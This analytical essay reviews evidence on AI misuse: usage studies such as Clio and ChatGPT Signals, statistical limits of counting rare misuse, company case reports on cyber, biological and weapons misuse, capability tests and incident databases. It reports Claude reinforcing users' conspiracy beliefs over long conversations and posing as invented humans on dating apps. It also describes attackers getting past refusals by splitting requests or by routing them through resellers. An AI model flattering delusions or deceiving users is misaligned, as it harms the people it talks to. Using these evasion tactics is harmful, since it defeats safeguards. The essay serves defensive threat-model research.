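Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude wrote on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set covering 18 worrying topics, such as illegal drug manufacture. The researchers attributed the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to the model's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the artificial conversations worse. Human reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

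These are good results for sorting common topics, but each artificial topic made up roughly a twentieth of its set. The misuse that concerns a frontier risk assessor might be one conversation in a million. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

The misuse that Clio found was plentiful and repetitive. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the accounts formed an automated network for producing spam. Another network repeatedly used one elaborate prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Other accounts were reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the suspicious groups and removed the accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations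 about politics, partly because it was worried about sophisticated disinformation. Most of what Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

The spam network is relevant to threat models because it spread a task over many accounts. A classifier that screens one conversation at a time can miss such a task, and an evaluation that tests whether the model will answer one dangerous question may not reflect how an attacker would get the answer. Someone planning a single attack would not need a spammer's volume, however, and the same tactic would be harder to notice if it took ten conversations instead of ten thousand.

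### What people ask ChatGPT for

Most published usage studies concern ordinary users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks use of ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by then. OpenAI says the study covered 1.5 million conversations. According to forklightning, a co-author's newsletter, the team used GPT-5 to classify messages by topic, user intent and whether they concerned work. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations.

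OpenAI now regularly publishes similar figures under the name Signals, based on a sample of one million messages a month. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, was the largest topic in September 2026 at 28.1%. Writing made up 21.4% and information seeking 20.2%.

ChatGPT is now so widely used that a novice's baseline should usually include a chatbot as well as a search engine. People also often use it for how-to advice and tutoring, which indirectly supports testing models on extended practical help. The support is only indirect because the share of messages on a topic does not show how people word their questions or what they do when a plan fails.

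Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, and that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese were among the fastest-growing languages in June 2026. Threat models that assume an attacker writes fluent English therefore cover a shrinking share of users, so developers should test both the model's help and its safeguards in other languages. The article also describes an analysis of new accounts, in which people sent about 50% more messages a day after six months and tried twice as many kinds of task. If practice also makes people better at getting help, a trial with volunteers new to the system will understate what an experienced user could do with it.

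Work use has also become less concentrated in the most common activities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. Search Engine Journal reports that the ten most common activities' share of a country's classified work messages fell, on average, from 56.0% in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that draws its test tasks from last year's records will miss some newer uses.

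Small differences in all these numbers deserve little trust. Signals uses the same classifier prompts as the 2025 study, yet it reports that information seeking made up 18.3% of messages in June 2025, while the study reports 24% by the middle of that year. The samples differ in design, as the study took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and averaged over 28 days. Whatever the reason, a gap of nearly six percentage points on a common, harmless topic suggests that rare and hidden uses will be hard to measure reliably.

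### Handing whole tasks to an agent

Many people now give long tasks to agents, which are models that can use tools and work for hours with little supervision. Chat records alone would miss this use, but the latest Anthropic Economic Index report, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), covers it. The report compares Claude's chat and Cowork products with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming. For each conversation, a classifier identified the main thing Claude produced, from more than 30 categories, and rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself.

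The rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, by an average of 0.37 points across all conversations. Differences in tasks explain only about a third of that gap. The rest arises because people delegate more of the same task in Claude Code. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median session in Claude Code contained a single human prompt. Stronger models might explain some of the gap, since Claude Code runs on them more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models.

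A threat model may assume that most attempts fail because a novice doesn't understand one stage well enough to ask about the next. An agent may remove the need to ask when the work is done entirely on a computer, but somebody still has to do laboratory work by hand. Developers should therefore test a model inside the product that people will use, with its tools, and should be wary of using chat results to judge the risk of cyber misuse. However, people who successfully delegate a blog post may not be able to delegate an intrusion, which is harder and which the agent may refuse.

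Records of agents could eventually be better evidence than records of chats. A chat record usually ends with advice and doesn't show whether the user followed it, while an agent's record can include the commands it ran, so an analyst can see where an attempt failed. Anthropic has analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and its public API to study how much autonomy people grant agents, how this changes with experience, and whether the agents take risky actions.

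In the June report, Claude's answers required, on average, about one more year of education to understand than the prompts did. A novice's clumsy question may therefore still get a sophisticated answer, although reading level is a poor proxy for accuracy, and an answer the user can't understand may not help. Anthropic also replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling. In the new data, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample can give a badly wrong estimate of the frequency of anything that comes in bursts, as attempts at misuse might after a widely reported attack.

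### Conversations that reinforce false beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for signs of "disempowerment" in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They define disempowerment as a person coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their values. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

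Severe potential for disempowerment was uncommon. The most frequent kind, in which Claude might severely distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In about one conversation in 300, the user appeared severely vulnerable. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean roughly 76,000 and 300,000 conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was more common in conversations on personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software development.

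In one pattern, users believed that others were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy, and the users' stories grew. Some users then acted on such beliefs and confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships. In data from users who sent feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and they note that the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

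The study contains no direct evidence about attackers, because the screening step excluded users who showed malicious intent. It is relevant to misuse because it bears on how someone comes to want to harm others and whether they persist. Threat models usually treat the attacker's motive as fixed and cover only what the AI model adds to their skill. But if a model agrees with a user for weeks that colleagues are plotting against them, it may also affect the motive. The study does not show that this leads to mass violence, and the actions it describes are far less severe. Developers could still test for the behaviour with little effort by having a simulated user with a growing grievance talk to the model for 50 turns. A test with a single question would miss the escalation. Developers should not rely on user approval to correct the behaviour, since users gave these conversations a thumbs-up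 more often than average.

The exact rates are uncertain. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this allows "severe" where a person would say "moderate". The rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the classifier had wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues describe their estimates of actual harm as a likely lower bound, because many people never return to report regret. They are right that this misses cases, but false alarms raise the estimates.

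### Counting rare misuse

False alarms become a much more serious problem when the behaviour is rarer. Suppose 100 out of 100 million conversations with a model are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 100,000 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
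| Ordinary | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million | about 100 million |

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. An analyst who assumed every flag was correct would conclude that one conversation in a thousand is malicious, when the actual rate is one in a million. False flags outnumber correct ones because malicious conversations are so rare, not because the classifier is bad.

The analyst can try to subtract the expected mistakes:

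estimated share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With perfect information, this gives (0.00100095 − 0.001) / (0.95 − 0.001), or one in a million, which is correct. But the analyst must know the false-flag rate almost exactly. If she believes it is 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives about 1,150 malicious conversations, and if she believes it is 0.101%, it gives about minus 950. Even with the exact rate, the estimate would be unreliable because the number of false flags varies by chance from one sample to the next. Its standard deviation is the square root of 100,000, or about 316, which is more than three times the number of malicious conversations.

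Trends are also hard to detect. If malicious conversations doubled to 200, the total number of flags would rise by about 0.1%. A modest increase in harmless users who set off the classifier would raise it more.

Staff could read all the flagged conversations. At two minutes each, this would take one person about two years. It would find most of the malicious conversations if the reader recognised them. A random sample of a thousand flagged conversations would contain one malicious conversation on average, and nearly 40% of such samples would contain none.

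A second classifier helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would cut the flags to about 90 true and 100 false. Clio's results give some reason to think the mistakes would be related. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers repeatedly flagged requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Another model could easily make the same errors. Clio can partly remedy this by grouping such mistakes so that staff can correct them together.

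The 95% catch rate may also be too high. Developers can estimate it only from examples that somebody has recognised as malicious, and users who disguise their purpose may be much harder to catch. If the true rate were 50%, the correct flags would fall from 95 to 50, but the total number of flags would hardly change, so the analyst would not notice the error.

Finally, a threat model needs the number of people who attempt an attack, and 100 malicious conversations could come from 100 people or from one person who kept trying. Usage records can lead investigators to individual cases and measure common abuses such as spam fairly well, but they cannot provide the base rate of attempted mass harm. A developer that presented its count of flagged conversations as that rate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

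### Misuse that leaves no record

Better classifiers would not detect misuse that happens outside the developer's service. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no record of the conversation to analyse. Attackers who expect monitoring have a reason to do this, so the records probably over-represent careless attackers. The research agenda for Anthropic's institute (Anthropic, 2026) lists as an open question whether anyone can build tools to observe how people use AI for harmful purposes.

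Records from one company are also a poor guide to another's users. Sharma and colleagues found that software development made up about 40% of Claude.ai conversations. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts coding help at 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. The categories differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset from a site where people compare models, they found a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. One company's records may also fail to reveal a harmful project if a person splits it between providers, because each provider sees only part of it.

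The published studies also leave out many business customers. Clio's published results excluded Team, Enterprise and developer accounts, and even its safety investigations excluded some trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data. OpenAI's Signals excludes Enterprise customers and Codex, its programming agent. Anthropic's January 2026 report and the June one narrow the gap by including traffic from developers who connect directly to its models. Leaving out business customers affects some threat models more than others. A novice working alone would most likely use a consumer product, so the studies at least cover the right kind of account. The well-funded team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons could buy business access or run its own model, so studies of consumers provide almost no evidence about it.

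Even for users whom the records cover, purpose and outcome often remain unknown. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish why somebody made a request. A student and an attacker can ask the same question about a disease. The conversation also does not show whether the attacker later bought the materials, failed in the laboratory or lost interest.

Surveys can fill some of this gap for ordinary users, but attackers are unlikely to reveal their plans in one. For the June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. Respondents thought AI could do more of their work than usage data for their occupations suggested. The sample was far from representative; only 12% of respondents were women.

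### The privacy objection

People tell AI systems things they would not tell a colleague, and many would object to the company studying their conversations, even through summaries. Tamkin and colleagues discuss several forms of this objection. Clio's safeguards could fail together, since models carry out most of them and may miss the same problems. A description that identifies no individual could still reveal something sensitive about a small community. The company, or a government that gained access, could use Clio for surveillance. Users who learn about Clio may also trust the assistant less.

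Anthropic's researchers reply that tests before release cover only the dangers someone anticipated, and that without a tool like Clio, a company must either have people read conversations or not know how its product does harm. They also argue that the underlying techniques were already widespread, that publishing the method is better than using it secretly, and that strict access controls and regular audits limit abuse. The automated privacy auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. All of this is reasonable, but Anthropic designed the safeguards, ran the tests and used its own models as judges, so a sceptical user has to take much of it on trust.

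A company can also loosen its safeguards as it finds new uses for the data. In 2024, the paper listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as one of its protections. Anthropic now lets visitors to its Economic Index explore use by US state. A count for a whole state doesn't threaten anyone's privacy, but the earlier limit no longer holds as a general rule.

For studies of ordinary usage, the loss of privacy seems small and the replies to privacy objections seem persuasive. Rare misuse is harder to study. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts, so a lone person planning an attack would never appear in its published results. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

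In the example of 100 million conversations, staff who read every flagged conversation to find 95 malicious ones would also read about 100,000 innocent ones, many of them on subjects close to violence, illness or crime. An independent second classifier would reduce the number of innocent conversations they read to about 100. Lowering the false-flag rate therefore protects privacy as much as it improves safety, and a developer that wants permission to look for rare misuse should publish that rate.

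## Case reports of detected misuse

Company investigators can use records of model usage to trace misuse to individual accounts, and some companies publish the findings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases cover cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, in which one company covertly trains its model on the output of another company's model. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024.

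A case report can show who the users were, what they were trying to do, and where they got stuck. People who build threat models need this information and can't get it from a count of flagged conversations. But companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders don't know how the unpublished cases compare.

### How investigators find and attribute a case

Investigations begin in different ways. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a virology grant application, and the content worried staff enough that they investigated the sender. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam ring that the company learned of through a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that another ring sent one of its bulk text messages to an OpenAI investigator.

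Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people, because a single account rarely shows the whole operation. They compare email addresses, network connections, working hours, languages and reused tools. OpenAI connected a set of Chinese-language accounts to a hacking group that two security firms were already tracking, partly because one account's email address had reportedly been used for phishing. In cases from February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes people who posed as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China.

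Clues like these are suggestive, but millions of people share a language and a time zone, and a careful operator can fake both. The companies often acknowledge this. OpenAI, for example, declined to attribute the activity of a group of Korean-speaking users, even though their language, hours and choice of subject matched what security researchers associate with North Korea. For a threat model, the type of actor, such as a state service, a criminal business or one person with a grudge, usually matters more than which government or gang was responsible. Anthropic reports that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind it, so the type of actor may be getting harder to determine.

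### Judging uplift without a comparison group

Anthropic's investigators use "uplift" broadly to mean how much more harm AI enabled, and in cyber cases they judge it by speed, scale and depth. An example of speed is a criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't define depth precisely, but the best example may be a group in the Chinese city of Changsha that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

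These figures describe what people did with AI. To judge uplift, investigators must also estimate what the same people would have done without it, and they can base that estimate only on their own experience. Trials with volunteers avoid this problem by including a comparison group.

Scale is somewhat easier to judge. A Chinese app studio ran a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 users. A paid worker who wrote one message every 20 seconds for eight hours a day, with no days off, would send about 20,000 messages in two weeks, so the studio would have needed nearly 120 such workers. A large criminal business could hire that many people, so Claude's main contribution was probably to make the scheme cheaper,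 which would matter more to a small group than to a large one.

Case reports occasionally show what happened after a model refused. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and the model declined. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found posts that matched the report, but few people had looked at them. The wider programme had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese models on its own computers, so it hardly needed ChatGPT, whereas a person working alone might have given up after the refusal.

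The same report contains a rough natural experiment on influence operations. A user connected with Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Getting an audience seems to have mattered most here, and an evaluation of how persuasively a model writes would not measure that step.

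### From help with phishing to agents that run operations

In October 2025, OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. It wrote that one Chinese-language group had mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows", such as better phishing emails and faster debugging. Most of the other people it caught were also adding AI to their existing methods. The models usually refused openly malicious requests, so users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

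A month later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack organisations around the world. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the agent ran commands, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and needed human input at only a few key moments. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated use AI this way. AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its report. In one, which Anthropic associates with Russian state espionage, agents tested the group's malware against security products and reworked it when it was detected. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

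Agents improved a great deal over those ten months, so some of this change is surely real. But the two companies' reports aren't a consistent series. OpenAI's October cases concern ChatGPT, while most of the accounts in Anthropic's largest study of cyber misuse used Claude Code, which can act on a computer. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers scams, social engineering and influence operations, so it doesn't show whether intrusions using OpenAI's models changed in the same way. At least one Google report, which Anthropic mentions, tracks hostile distillation instead.

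Anthropic also concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best evidence is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. Other cases support the conclusion less well. Two of the Changsha operators were undergraduates, but they studied computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. The Russian group's methods resembled those of a state intelligence service. The cases are better evidence that AI lets a few skilled people do the work of a large team than that it lets a beginner do the work of an expert. To test for the first possibility, a developer should measure how much work an experienced operator can supervise at once.

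### What a standard attack taxonomy captured

In a more systematic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the individual techniques, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks. In the catalogue, a tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage, such as avoiding detection, and a technique is a way to achieve it. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

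Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network. Between the first and second halves of the year, attempts to identify accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle, and the most common techniques barely changed.

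Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. They preferred addition because they wanted to notice, for example, an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a dangerous program without wanting to harm anyone. Addition makes sense for deciding which accounts to look at, but the resulting score doesn't measure expected harm. They acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

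The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. The selection of accounts could explain more of it, since the study included only those that investigators had documented in enough detail. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators documented 300 accounts in the first half, 100 of them risky. If they documented the same number of risky accounts in the second half but only 79 others, the risky share would rise to 56%. Guru and colleagues also claim that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but a share within a selected sample can't establish that.

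All the observations fit somewhere in the ATT&CK catalogue, but it had no entry for what made the worst case dangerous. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because an agent connected the steps, decided what to do next and acted without waiting for a person, which a list of techniques doesn't show.

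Capability evaluations can have the same blind spot. If a developer tests a model on reconnaissance, malware and data theft separately, it may not learn whether the model can combine them. Tests of complete operations, such as the multistage challenges in CyScenarioBench, more closely resemble the most serious case in this study. Anthropic drew a similar lesson for its safeguards and is developing ways to detect operations that run autonomously over many steps, as well as individual forbidden requests.

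### Five cases of dual-use biology

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people may have misused its platform for biological weapons development. All five cases it reports involve working scientists whose research could contribute to medicines or to weapons. It withholds the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

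The blocked grant application concerned changes to a mosquito-borne virus, including changes to how well it spreads. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had set up another company's model to answer sensitive questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days.

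In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of research on its stronger models, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited. That is plausible, given what these models could do. Still, the researcher found the help worth weeks of effort, and Anthropic was assessing its own product from conversations that outsiders cannot read. The case is also some evidence that the classifiers worked, since Anthropic thinks a more capable model would have provided substantially more uplift.

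A customer of a different reseller used the newer Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus, and the classifiers allowed it. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. The classifier mostly did not block Claude from helping them, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. One of the two asked Claude to leave the identity of certain biological agents vague in official progress reports. Involvement in a weapons programme would explain that request, but the researcher might also have feared that competitors would steal an idea.

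The conversations could not show what the scientists intended, and even an honest answer from them might not have helped. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed that their work was basic or defensive science. In such a programme, the intent that matters is that of whoever directs the research, and the model may never talk to that person. Anthropic concludes that content filters can't separate good uses from bad ones in this area. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

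None of the users in the five cases resembles the novice in Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons. The threshold for novel weapons is a closer fit, but it assumes a team that struggles to recruit world-leading specialists. These users already had scientific training, and several had institutional support. A threat model for state-supported laboratories would need an estimate of how much AI speeds up their research, which experiments on novices can't provide.

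These cases don't show that novices are unimportant, since a novice who asks openly for a weapon will probably be refused and leave nothing notable for a company to publish. The cases over-represent scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, which a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken. The closest thing to a denominator comes from a 30-day review of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not treat its cases as evidence that Claude is currently bringing a biological attack closer.

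### From observed misuse to tests of targeting and weapons work

The September 2026 report added a category for conventional weapons, with six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, and managed several copies of Claude like a small team. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. In Russia, freelancers worked on software for a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets. Anthropic also found someone linked to Iran compiling public information about US naval forces into recommendations for targeting them.

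The same month, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, published new evaluations of intelligence targeting and weapons engineering. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the tasks.

One targeting test used simulated social media posts from two fictional protest movements. The model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an intelligence agency. A typical sample contained about 37,000 words, which an analyst would need an estimated two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. The estimate for the analyst covers only reading time, so this comparison doesn't show whether an analyst would have done the task better.

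In another test, models had to identify where a social media photograph was taken, without using search tools. Anthropic had no human results on these photographs, so it used results from GeoGuessr, a game in which people identify places from street-level images. The median error was 151 km for players in the top 0.01% and 37 km for Mythos Preview. Anthropic infers that the best models are approaching superhuman ability. The comparison is loose, though, because the players saw different images and could move around the scene, while the models saw one still picture.

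The testers also had models estimate where people lived from a week of their tweets, taken from an old public collection with known locations. The lowest median errors were about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 people within a kilometre of home, usually because they had mentioned a street, a venue or a student residence. To check that the models hadn't memorised the collection, the testers gave them only the users' pseudonyms, and none did better than the New York guess.

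In the weapons tests, a model wrote flight software for a simulated drone and revised it based on the drone's performance over a fixed number of launches. The drone had to hit a vehicle, drop a payload near a target, or navigate when its satellite signal was missing or false. The table gives each model's median error on the photographs and how often its drone hit the vehicle. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

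| Model | Photograph error | Hits on an easily visible parked car | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 70% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 53% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 80% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 15% | 1.6% |

No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or sat among decoys. The payload test was much easier with a stationary target, which Opus 5 and Mythos 5 hit on almost every flight. When the target weaved and the wind gusted, Opus 5 succeeded 28% of the time and the other models rarely did. No model handled the hardest navigation setting well.

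The models' ranking changes between columns, so a developer can't assume that its strongest model at one of these tasks is also its strongest at another. Small differences in the drone results may be due to chance. Each figure for the parked car comes from 60 launches, 12 from each of five coding sessions. Launches within a session share much of their code, so one unusually good or bad session could account for most of the gap between 70% and 53%.

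Anthropic considers the drone results a lower bound, since the models had no internet access and no human partner. It also acknowledges that it used simulations and didn't measure uplift directly. There was no comparison group of human engineers.

Anthropic writes that it focused one set of tests on drone warfare because its investigators had seen people misusing models for it. It doesn't give this reason for the targeting tests, which it justifies by arguing that the high cost of analysts' labour has long protected people from scrutiny. It calls the evaluations as a whole "complementary" to the investigations. In Anthropic's account, the cases show that people are trying to use models for this work, and the tests track how quickly the models are getting better at it.

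The link between misuse and safeguards is clearer. Anthropic introduced classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development after it found such misuse. It did not wait for a model to pass a capability threshold, and its framework has none for conventional weapons. It concedes that the classifiers will be imperfect because much of the same engineering has peaceful uses. Even so, this is a good example of a company learning from deployment evidence about a harm that its list of catastrophic risks left out.

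The tests don't yet closely resemble the cases. The people in the weapons development cases already had expertise and hardware, and used Claude to do more with them. A closer test would give experienced engineers limited time to complete a task with or without the model. The tests also omit purchasing, although a Russian buyer used Claude to find intermediaries and write documents for goods he likely sold to military customers. Anthropic expects shortages of materials to keep limiting many weapons projects, so help with procurement may matter as much as help with code.

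### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and aren't typical. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is, or to conclude that two areas with five or six cases each are equally dangerous. Selecting cases this way is defensible, because a report of typical misuse would consist mostly of spam and simple fraud, and would warn nobody about new threats. A single well-documented case, even an unusual one, is enough to refute the assumption that nobody would attempt something.

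The people who avoided detection are a bigger problem. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers away, or attackers may have hidden better. Banned attackers can also continue their work where Anthropic can't see it. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude, and many attackers use several companies' models, as OpenAI has repeatedly found.

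Outsiders can check some claims. Microsoft had separately described a technique that the Russian espionage group used against hotel guests, and the FBI had warned the public about a fake legal service that appears in OpenAI's February report. Both AI companies share technical traces that other organisations can search for on their own systems. OpenAI also revised its assessment of a Russian influence operation after researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, found that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. Those partnerships had led OpenAI to overrate the operation's reach.

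Other apparent confirmation relies on the company's own report. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, describes the November 2025 espionage campaign but cites Anthropic's report. In the biological cases, outsiders have no names to investigate. OpenAI cautions that its evidence about how much money scammers made comes mainly from what the scammers typed, and that they may exaggerate to impress their bosses.

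Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's complaint that companies publish what suits them applies here too. One of Anthropic's seven areas is competitors copying its models, and its article on the weapons tests ends by supporting limits on the supply of advanced chips to authoritarian states. These interests give readers reason to be wary of how the company selects and interprets its cases. The reported facts can still be true, and some of them embarrass the company. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the sampled dating conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. In an Iranian malware case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller pieces.

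Companies could answer part of the criticism without exposing victims or investigative methods. For each area of misuse, they could publish how many operations they investigated, how many they confirmed, and how they chose which cases to describe. They could also let independent researchers read a random sample of the confirmed cases in confidence.

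## Incident databases and public reports of harm

A company's investigators see only what happens on its own service. Public incident databases rely on reports from journalists, courts and victims, so they can cover harms from any company's models, including open-weight models that leave no usage records. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

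### How a news story becomes a record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. The database's editors accept allegations and near misses as well as proven harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). They attach each report to an existing incident or open a new one. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that the database had 5,499 reports covering 1,366 incidents by March 2026, or about four per incident. If an editor misses a match, the database counts one event as two incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to suggest likely matches.

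The OECD automates most of this work. Its software groups news articles about the same event, and language models then label the event. An event is an "incident" if AI led to harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The hazard category is very broad. Hazards dated 10 November 2026 include a German official's forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

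The monitor publishes a reason for each label, which makes some mistakes easy to spot. In an entry about a warning from Hyderabad's police commissioner, the summary describes hackers using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the monitor classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred. The monitor labels a November entry about Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident because of a break-in in June.

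The most important thing to record about misuse is whether somebody intended the harm. A classification from MIT includes intent, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's classifications to all of its records. MIT's own tracker therefore uses language models to classify incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers. For now, anyone counting deliberate misuse has to rely on automated labels or read the records.

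### Why the counts grow

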